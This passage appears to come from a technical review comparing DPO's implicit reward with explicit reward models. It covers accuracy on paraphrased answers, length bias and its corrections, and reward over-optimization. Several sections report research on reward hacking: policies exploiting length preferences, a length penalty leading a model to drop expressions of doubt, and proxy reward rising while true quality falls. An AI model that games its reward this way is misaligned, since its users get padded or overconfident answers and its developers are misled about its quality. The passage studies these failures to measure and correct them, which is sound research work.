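The implicit reward handled new prompts well, but it was wrong almost every time when answers were reworded. This is worse than the 50% in the theorem because negative values of ρ can reverse the ranking in longer answers. A paraphrase of a chosen answer uses different tokens in similar contexts, so its reward falls when the chosen answer's reward rises. For the same reason, a paraphrase of a rejected answer gains reward.

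The choice of sentences probably made the accuracy figure more extreme. Both paraphrases of the chosen answers begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected answers in the training data. An implicit reward that learned to score answers lower for opening with "My" would also score these paraphrases lower. It would still be relying on superficial tokens, so this supports the explanation. But the accuracy might have been 30% or 60% with different paraphrases, and the experiment doesn't show that rewording generally reverses an implicit reward's preferences.

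The explicit reward's perfect score agrees with the theorem more directly. Razin and colleagues computed u* from the hidden states of the untrained models, and it correctly ordered all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others.

### Other differences between the two rewards

The two rewards also differ in ways unrelated to shared tokens. An explicit reward model uses only the hidden state at the end of the answer, while the implicit reward uses one for every token, including those partway through a thought. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability.

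Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained an explicit reward model on the average of all the hidden states in the answer, and an implicit reward that left out the reference model. Neither change removed the gap on reworded answers.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models. They trained three rewards from the same starting model on the same pairs: an explicit reward model, a sum of token log-probabilities without a reference model, and DPO's usual implicit reward. On held-out pairs, the explicit reward was the most accurate and DPO's the least. Scoring token by token therefore reduced accuracy, and adding the reference model reduced it further.

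Swamy and colleagues had each reward pick the best of N new summaries, and GPT-4o judged the choices. The explicit reward again did better, provided N was large enough. Here it was ahead on familiar data too, in contrast to Lin and colleagues' result.

A reward model can outperform the implicit reward without an extra output layer. Razin and colleagues also trained models to judge whether a given answer was correct, using the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on chat, these models scored 71.4% on new UltraFeedback pairs and 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated ones, both well above the implicit reward. After training on maths, they scored 91.8% on the RewardBench maths pairs, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. They use the same unembedding layer as the implicit reward, but like the ordinary explicit reward model, they score an answer only after processing all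 of it.

### Is judging easier because it doesn't require writing?

Many people would give a simpler explanation, which is that recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty a generation-verification gap. An explicit reward model only has to recognize good answers, whereas DPO trains a model that must also write them, so perhaps the harder task makes it worse at judging them.

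*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, makes a similar argument. It reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit DPO's objective. It also attributes part of the problem to vocabulary size, since DPO works through the probabilities of a very large number of tokens, most of them rare.

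The paper proposes computing the reward without the softmax, the step that turns the model's logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In the four-word example, the synonym "certainly" would then no longer lose reward when "yes" gains, but it wouldn't gain any either, because its own row of weights still doesn't change. Removing the softmax also breaks the link to the RLHF objective, since that link depends on the reward being a ratio of probabilities.

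#### The case from summaries

Swamy and colleagues give the most developed version of the argument. They begin with the puzzle that training an explicit reward model first helps, even though it can't add any information about people's preferences. If the explicit reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, training with or without this step should lead to the same policy, as in the analysis by Shi and colleagues.

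In their experiments, a policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, an explicit reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as ordinary DPO, yet GPT-4o preferred the summaries from this online version. The gap stayed roughly constant, at 10 to 12 points of win rate, whether the reward model and the policy were trained on all of the human data or only a fraction.

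Swamy and colleagues suggest that a simple rule for judging can correspond to a complicated rule for writing. "Prefer summaries that mention the main event" is a short rule, but a policy that follows it must decide at each word how to fit the event in. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so training an explicit reward model should find a simple reward first. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search among all policies. Shi and colleagues similarly argued that the implicit reward has to encode a forecast for every possible beginning of an answer.

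Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large model. Nearly tripling the online training data by adding prompts hardly improved the policy, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from more data alone.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the online version would lose its advantage if writing were no harder than judging, and they tested this in two ways.

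- They limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. The online version then improved on ordinary DPO by about 1 point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a summary that a person wrote. A simple judge would need to know the human summary, and a policy that knew it could just copy it. The online version brought no improvement.

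Another explanation for the ROUGE-L result is that the explicit reward model may have learned this reward badly, because it doesn't see the human summary, and so given poor labels. The two-word result is harder to dismiss. It is also in slight tension with the theorem by Razin and colleagues, which concerns very short answers and gives the explicit reward a clear advantage on them. The two may be compatible if two-word summaries reuse enough words from the training pairs that the implicit reward's weakness doesn't matter.

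#### The case against

Razin and colleagues argue that a model can learn to judge answers with its implicit reward without learning to generate good ones, because an answer can have a high implicit reward while its probability stays tiny.

They prove that an implicit reward can put every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if

```
probability of writing a correct answer  ≤  e^(δ/β) × the reference model's probability of doing so
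```

With δ and β both equal to 0.1, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy can have perfect reward accuracy and still produce a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but no efficient general method of finding one is known. Each prompt described a network of 10 points. The chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer listed the same points in an order that didn't work. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on 200 others.

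| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Reward accuracy, new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid routes written by the policy | – | None |

The policy had one attempt at each of the 1,200 networks and produced no valid routes, but its implicit reward identified valid routes slightly better than the explicit reward model did. This refutes the simple version of the rival explanation, that a policy bad at generating answers is also bad at judging them.

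This result is less decisive against Swamy and colleagues, because the task suits a reward that adds up token by token. A list of all 10 points is a valid route if each point connects to the next and the last connects to the first, so a model can check almost every step as it reads, without looking ahead. A summary's quality can't be checked this way, because the omission of a main event isn't located at any particular word. An implicit reward might still need more data than an explicit one to learn that kind of quality, even though it doesn't have to write good summaries.

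#### Two different things to explain

Part of the dispute disappears once we separate reward accuracy from policy quality. Razin and colleagues compare how well two rewards rank given answers. Swamy and colleagues mostly compare the answers that two policies generate, although they also apply their explanation to the difference in reward accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why DPO often produces a worse policy than RLHF, but not that it explains why the implicit reward is less accurate.

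For reward accuracy, the token-based explanation has better evidence than the difficulty of writing, because only the former explains why a reward trained on one set of maths solutions can fail on another. For policies, the two-word experiment gives some evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but other causes are possible. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO also suffers when the policy can't express the true reward. How widely a reward model spreads its scores also affects how fast reinforcement learning can improve a policy, whatever the reward model's accuracy.

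### What benchmarks of finished models add

Developers choosing a reward model usually look at benchmarks of published models instead of controlled experiments. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models can adapt to what a user has asked for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and chatty, and four versions of the prompt, each describing a situation that only one answer fits. A request to define armed robbery, for example, might come from someone drafting a legal document or from someone preparing a talk for teenagers.

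| Model | Kind of reward | Correct between two answers | Picks the right one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 25% |

The gap of nearly 15 points between the best explicit model and the best implicit one is weak evidence about the two kinds of reward, because the models have different starting points and different training data. The gap is half as large between the two Tülu models, which share a base model. Even that comparison isn't controlled like those of Lin, Razin and Swamy and their respective colleagues, because the preference pairs and the amount of training may have differed. An explicit reward doesn't guarantee a higher score either, since RM-Mistral-7B, one of the eight explicit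 models that score answers with an output layer, got 50.0%, below both DPO models.

Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether a model ranked the four answers in the same order all three times. The two DPO models kept the same order in 56% and 59% of cases, close to the best explicit model's 60%. The DPO models' sensitivity to wording evidently doesn't extend to prompts, which fits the paraphrase experiment, where new prompts caused no problems.

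But a reward can also be consistent because it depends too little on the prompt. A reward that didn't depend on the prompt at all would be perfectly consistent, since it would rank the four answers the same way every time. Because each answer is right for exactly one version of the prompt, such a reward would be correct on 50% of pairs and pick the right answer out of four 25% of the time. The DPO models aren't far above those figures.

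Accuracy can miss changes that consistency and similar measures detect. If rewording lowers a model's predicted probability for the chosen answer from 90% to 60%, the model still counts as correct, although its reward margin has shrunk from 2.2 to 0.4. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring the fall in this probability directly. The method compares each preference pair before and after one of ten kinds of realistic disturbance, such as typing errors in the prompt or a change in the answers' format. A reward model fails the audit for a given kind of disturbance if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a user-set limit.

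Comparing the fall in predicted probability between explicit and implicit rewards requires some care, because a DPO model's predicted probabilities depend on beta. When beta is small, they are all close to 50% and can hardly fall. Zang and colleagues divide the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls across pairs, which removes most of this effect when the margins are small.

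## Why do both rewards drift towards longer answers?

Language models often write longer answers after preference training, whether with RLHF or DPO. The extra text may be useful, but a reward can also rise with length when nothing else about the answer improves. This length bias has two sources. People and AI judges often choose the longer of two answers, so any reward trained on their choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. DPO's implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, so length can affect it even without bias in the data.

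### Longer answers win slightly more often

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence on explicit reward models in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama 7B reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers to questions; Stack Exchange answers, compared by upvotes; and RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-generated labels. They then trained policies against these reward models with PPO.

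| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between explicit reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
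| Win rate against the starting model, PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The dataset labels favor longer answers only slightly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward based only on which answer is longer would score the longer one 0.23 higher on WebGPT and 0.54 higher on RLCD. The correlations between reward and length are high because these reward models learned little besides length. On WebGPT, reward accuracy was only 61.5%, so length could account for most of the variation in scores even if each extra token added very little.

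Singhal and colleagues also followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the margin between the two answers' rewards stayed close to zero. When the margin was large, the longer answer usually had the higher reward, and this was true of nearly all the pairs that a reward model ranked wrongly by a large margin.

In the last two rows of the table, a reward that only counts tokens did about as well as a trained reward model. The AI judge that decided the win rates may have favored long answers, but training for length must have changed something besides length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained for length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with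 repetition, so it had to write more descriptive ones.

AI judges may add to the bias in the data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models, judged by GPT-4, in which a model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in its answers. Better models may also give more informative answers, so bias may not explain all of the correlation.

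### The implicit reward adds up over tokens

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum as well:

```
r̂(x, y) = β × sum over tokens t of
          [ log π(t | text before t) − log π_ref(t | text before t) ]
```

Suppose one answer has 500 tokens and another has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of the tokens in each by an average of 0.02 nats. At a beta of 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.1 × 500 × 0.02 = 1.0 and 0.1 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.2. The difference of 0.8 gives the longer answer a predicted 69% chance of winning, even though the average increase per token is the same in both.

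| Average change per token | Implicit reward, 500 tokens | Implicit reward, 100 tokens | Predicted wins for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 nats | 1.0 | 0.2 | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.02 nats | −1.0 | −0.2 | 31% |

The last row matters because training often makes the answers in the training pairs less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Summing over tokens magnifies the change per token, so a longer answer lowers the reward when that change is negative and raises it only when the change is positive.

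Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute much of DPO's wordiness to the way its implicit reward is summed over tokens. They argue that the sum inflates the reward margin when the chosen answer is longer and shrinks it when the chosen answer is shorter, so DPO learns mainly from long chosen answers. They consider this weakness specific to DPO, because an explicit reward model gives each answer a single number instead of a total over tokens.

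This argument holds only if both answers change in the same direction. If each token of the chosen answer gains 0.02 nats and each token of the rejected answer loses 0.02, the margin between the 500-token and the 100-token answer is 0.1 × (10 + 2) = 1.2, whichever is chosen. If both answers gain 0.02 per token, the margin is 0.8 when the long answer is chosen and −0.8 when the short one is. If both lose 0.02 per token, as they may under displacement, the signs reverse and DPO underestimates the long chosen answers.

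### Counting the same number of tokens in both answers

Lu and colleagues tested their account with a method called SamPO, which gives both answers the same number of terms. If the shorter answer has m tokens, SamPO draws m tokens at random from the longer one and ignores the rest:

```
margin = β × ( sum of log-ratios over m tokens of the chosen answer
             − sum of log-ratios over m tokens of the rejected answer )
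```

In the example with a gain of 0.02 nats per token, m is 100 and both answers get about 0.2, so the predicted win rate is 50%.

The experiment used two sets of 27,000 pairs built from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks for Tulu 2 13B, an open model that scored 49.7 before preference training.

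| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen answers were shorter, DPO lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0, while the model trained with SamPO scored 33.9. Both methods used the same pairs, so the content of the pairs can't explain the gap, and the number of tokens in the sum clearly matters.

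Still, this isn't quite evidence that the sum makes models wordy. When the rejected answer is longer, most of the tokens in the loss belong to text that DPO is making less likely. Lowering the probability of that much text may be what damages the model, and SamPO would help with that too.

The lengths of the models' own answers are a more direct test, and the results are mixed. After training on all of UltraFeedback, Tulu's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts grew from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and to 339 with SamPO, so equalizing token counts removed about 30% of the growth. DPO didn't lengthen the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, and SamPO shortened them from 421 tokens to 375. With Pythia 2.8B, SamPO cut the average answer in Anthropic's dialogue task from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened summaries of Reddit posts from 54 to 70.

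*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plots DPO's loss on 1,000 random pairs against the difference in length between the two answers, and concludes that DPO prioritizes pairs with a longer chosen answer. Its method gives progressively less weight to later tokens, which reduces this imbalance. Taken together, these results show that summing over tokens is a cause of length bias, but probably not the largest one in every setting.

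### Answers that the policy writes itself

A policy's answers can lengthen by far more than the gap in length between the chosen and rejected answers it was trained on. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and in the Reddit summaries the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Park and colleagues found that after DPO on these data, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and that smaller values of beta led to longer answers.

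Park and colleagues then found that length had little or no relation to implicit reward for answers from the training data, but explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward for answers written by the trained policy. They conclude that DPO has the same problem as RLHF. The reward is sound on familiar answers but overvalues length on unfamiliar ones, and the policy moves towards these errors.

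Part of this pattern follows from the token sum alone. When the policy picks the next token, the average log-ratio of that token is a KL divergence, which is never negative:

```
average of log( π(t) / π_ref(t) ), over tokens t that the policy picks  ≥  0
```

Each token that the policy writes therefore adds to the implicit reward on average, so longer answers tend to have higher rewards. This is true of any policy that differs from its reference model, even one trained on perfectly balanced data. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, the policy's own answers would look like the first row of the earlier table. The same isn't true of answers from the dataset, which may be why their rewards showed no such trend. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a learned preference for length than it appears to be. The doubling of answer length still needs another explanation, since the implicit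 reward adding up over tokens doesn't by itself make a policy write longer answers.

The effect becomes a practical problem when developers use an implicit reward to label new pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called DICE that does this. A DPO-trained model wrote several answers to each prompt. The answer with the highest implicit reward became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer on average, whereas lengths were nearly balanced in UltraFeedback, the source of the original training pairs. Picking the two extremes from several answers probably widened the gap.

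Chen and colleagues correct the labels by subtracting a penalty for each character:

```
corrected reward = r̂(x, y) − α × length of y in characters
```

They choose α so that the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers is as close to zero as possible. With an α of 0.023, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones. Trying a new α takes little compute, because it only means relabelling the answers, not training the model again. But this method assumes that longer answers to the same prompt are no better on average than shorter ones. An average near zero can also hide a preference for long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

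### Penalizing length during training

Park and colleagues put the penalty into training itself. They start from the RLHF objective and subtract α for every token the policy writes:

```
average reward − α × average length − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The steps that lead from the RLHF objective to DPO then give this loss, where |y| is the number of tokens in answer y:

```
loss = −log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) + α × ( |chosen| − |rejected| ) )
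```

The penalty has a plus sign because length already explains part of the annotator's choice, so the policy has to learn only the rest. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 60, and α is 0.01. The extra term is then 0.4, and the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.40 instead of 0.50. If the lengths are swapped, the weight is 0.60.

With the penalty, answers were only slightly longer than before DPO. Their win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4, was slightly higher than ordinary DPO's in the dialogue task and slightly lower for summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so achieving a similar win rate with much shorter ones is a good result.

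A larger beta also shortens answers, but it limits everything else the policy could learn. When Park and colleagues compared policies with similar answer lengths, those trained with the penalty and a small beta had win rates close to 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher for summaries than those trained with a beta of 0.5.

In the dialogue task, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data, and its win rate peaked there. The policy trained with the penalty improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues think ordinary DPO quickly learns the judge's preference for longer answers and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

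Even with the penalty, length still explained at least 30% of the variance in implicit reward on the policy's own answers. We would expect this if the relation between length and implicit reward comes partly from the reward being a sum over tokens.

### Shorter answers, but less accurate ones

A length penalty is even easier to add to an explicit reward, but it can have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a reinforcement learning algorithm, using a strong recent reward model and the reward

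```
explicit reward − λ × tokens / 100
```

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 80% | 84% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused their decline. The model also became worse at matching its stated confidence to whether it was right.

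Lamparth and colleagues explain that reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and a length penalty further encourages the policy to omit it. They call this bias substitution, because training pressure moves from one superficial feature to another. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, so the size of the damage may differ with others, but it shows that a fall in average length is not enough to call a correction successful. They also surveyed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training, and none came with enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift.

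### Averaging over tokens

Dividing by the number of tokens turns the sum into an average:

```
length-normalized DPO:   reward = ( β / |y| ) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )
SimPO:                   reward = ( β / |y| ) × log π(y | x)
```

SimPO also leaves out the reference model and subtracts a constant offset from the margin. Under length-normalized DPO, the two answers that gain 0.02 nats per token get equal rewards, whatever their lengths. Developers still use length-normalized DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, explains that the average was chosen to remove length bias. Khorasani and colleagues also divide by length in one version of their method.

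Beta has to be much larger than in ordinary DPO because an average of the log-ratios is much smaller than their sum. *Limite 1B* sets it to 5. Each token's log-ratio is then multiplied by 5/100 = 0.05 in a 100-token answer and by 0.01 in a 500-token answer, whereas ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1 multiplies every token's log-ratio by 0.1. Averaging therefore also weights text unevenly, giving a token in the shorter answer five times as much influence on the margin.

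*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits length-normalized DPO with more concise answers and more stable training. But in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), whose method gives some tokens more weight than others, adding length normalization significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper's explanation is that the policy then maximizes the average reward per token at the expense of the answer's total reward. For example, a useful but unremarkable final paragraph can lower the average even though it raises the total. Normalization also reduces the effective beta, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

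*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents SimPO's average as a direct answer to length bias, but its effect varied widely in experiments by Lu and colleagues. On Anthropic's dialogue data, SimPO's answers averaged fewer than 15 tokens. Where the dataset's preferred answer was "I'll give you the links", for example, the SimPO policy wrote just "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to those of the starting model 79% of the time, so a judge can favour answers that are too short as well as ones that are too long. On Reddit summaries, SimPO won only 33% of the time, and some of its summaries were ungrammatical.

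With Tulu 2 13B, SimPO lengthened answers from 262 tokens to 336 and lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.6 to 29.6. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it shortened answers to 375 tokens and did much better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Lu and colleagues kept almost all settings the same across methods, which may have disadvantaged SimPO because it is sensitive to its offset. They also tested an average rescaled to the usual size of a sum, which gave shorter answers than SamPO with Tulu (283 tokens against 339) but lower scores.

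SamPO avoids the change of scale, but its sampling can miss what makes an answer better. When it draws 100 tokens from a 500-token answer, each token has a 20% chance of counting in that step. If the answer is better because of one short sentence, the loss will usually leave out most of that sentence.

### Controlling for length in evaluation

Developers can also leave the reward as it is and correct the test. AlpacaEval 2 does this by fitting a logistic model to the judge's choices:

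```
P(the tested model wins) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )
```

The length term depends on how much longer the tested model's answer is than the reference answer. Setting it to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if the two answers were equally long.

Controlling for length can reverse a conclusion. Lu and colleagues trained Tulu with an iterative form of DPO that keeps updating the reference model. Compared with ordinary DPO, the raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.2%, but the apparent improvement came from longer answers, which grew from 372 to 400 tokens. The length-controlled win rate fell from 15.0% to 14.2%.

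Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another* that this correction fits its length adjustment across many instructions at once, although the effect of length can differ between instructions. They found the same problem in an earlier method that calibrates explicit rewards. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to choose between, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

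### When the extra length is worth having

A request for a full proof or a detailed travel plan needs a long answer, and even a short question sometimes needs a caveat. A per-token penalty reduces the reward for this useful text as much as for repetition, because it depends only on the number of tokens. Suppose a 30-token warning about a drug interaction raises an answer's reward by 0.2. A penalty of 0.01 per token subtracts 0.3, so the policy gets a higher net reward by leaving the warning out.

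Singhal and colleagues saw a possible loss of this kind when they balanced their training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely above guessing, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack Exchange. These figures overstate the loss, because the test pairs still favoured longer answers, and a reward model that stops using length as a shortcut should lose some accuracy on them. Balancing also meant discarding pairs, which left less training data.

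The policies are better evidence, but their results are mixed. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the judge preferred its answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing shortened the answers only from 94 tokens to 82, and the judge preferred them 44% of the time. The extra length on Stack Exchange seems to have been mostly padding. On RLCD, either the shorter answers had lost something useful or the judge favored longer ones.

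Developers want to remove the effect of length among answers of equal quality. Ordinary preference data rarely contain such answers, because a longer answer usually differs in content too. With mathematics problems, researchers can hold one important part of quality fixed.

### Newer reward models can favour brevity

Fein and colleagues used this idea to test five explicit reward models. For each GSM8K problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 100 solutions, then took one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation, which raised the average to 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. If length made no difference, the two rates would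 be equal.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, prefers longer answers. It did no better than guessing when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% score reflects length rather than an ability to check mathematics. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected.

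These models more often preferred an incorrect solution once the correct one was padded. That is a fault, whereas preferring a concise correct solution to a padded one would be reasonable. Some of the drop in accuracy may be justified, because a small model wrote the longer versions and could have introduced mistakes.

Their correction works on the hidden state from which the reward model computes its score. They average the hidden states of verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then remove the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

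```
h′ = h − ( p · h ) p
```

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, correctness and verbosity, and the reward model adds the first and subtracts half of the second.

| Solution | Hidden state | Reward | Reward without the verbosity part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Verbose, correct | (2, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Concise, incorrect | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

Before the correction, the incorrect solution gets a higher reward than the verbose correct one. Afterwards, both correct solutions get higher rewards than the incorrect one. The same correction works when a reward model gives verbose answers higher rewards, because it removes the verbosity direction whether that direction raises or lowers the reward. Real hidden states are messier, and if the verbosity direction also carries some information about quality, the correction removes that too.

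On the GSM8K pairs, the correction narrowed the gap for all five models and hardly changed the newer models' accuracy on concise solutions. DeBERTa dropped to about chance on the verbose solutions as well, which is a more accurate measure of its ability. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa and the AllenAI model lost the most, about two points each.

Although the newer models penalize length elsewhere, their rewards rose with answer length on RewardBench 2. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers may be better on those prompts, or the models may favour longer answers in conversation and shorter ones in mathematics. The correction cut DeBERTa's correlation to 0.07 but slightly raised those of the newer models, because it undid their penalty on length.

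Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.08 to 0.01, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose share rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points.

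## What happens when each reward is used to train a model further?

Training changes which answers a policy writes, so a reward that ranks existing answers well may still be a poor guide for further training. In RLHF, the explicit reward model scores the policy's new answers during training. If the policy starts opening every explanation with an apology, the reward model scores those answers, and reinforcement learning makes them more or less common. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so if no pair contains an apology, the loss doesn't respond directly to the new habit.

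Scoring new answers also carries a risk, because training favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. The reward can then keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

### Over-optimizing an explicit reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train and validate smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They tested both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

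With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the curves:

```
best-of-n:                gain in gold reward = d × ( a − b × d )
reinforcement learning:   gain in gold reward = d × ( a − b × log d )
```

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at one standard deviation of the gold score when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a gain of only 0.66 standard deviations, even though the proxy score is higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

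Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training for four passes over the same data didn't.

A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy. It limited the damage from a flawed reward only by stopping the policy earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

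Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the gold score should then rise half as much as the proxy score and never fall. The proxy must also have systematic errors, such as a preference for longer responses that continues after the extra text has stopped being useful.

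### Over-optimizing without a separate reward model

DPO has no fixed proxy, since its implicit reward changes with the policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues still found similar curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening a margin once it reaches a fixed size. They tried seven values of beta for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

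Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. When beta allowed a large KL divergence, policies often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d. The similar shape is therefore weak evidence that both kinds of training fail for the same reason.

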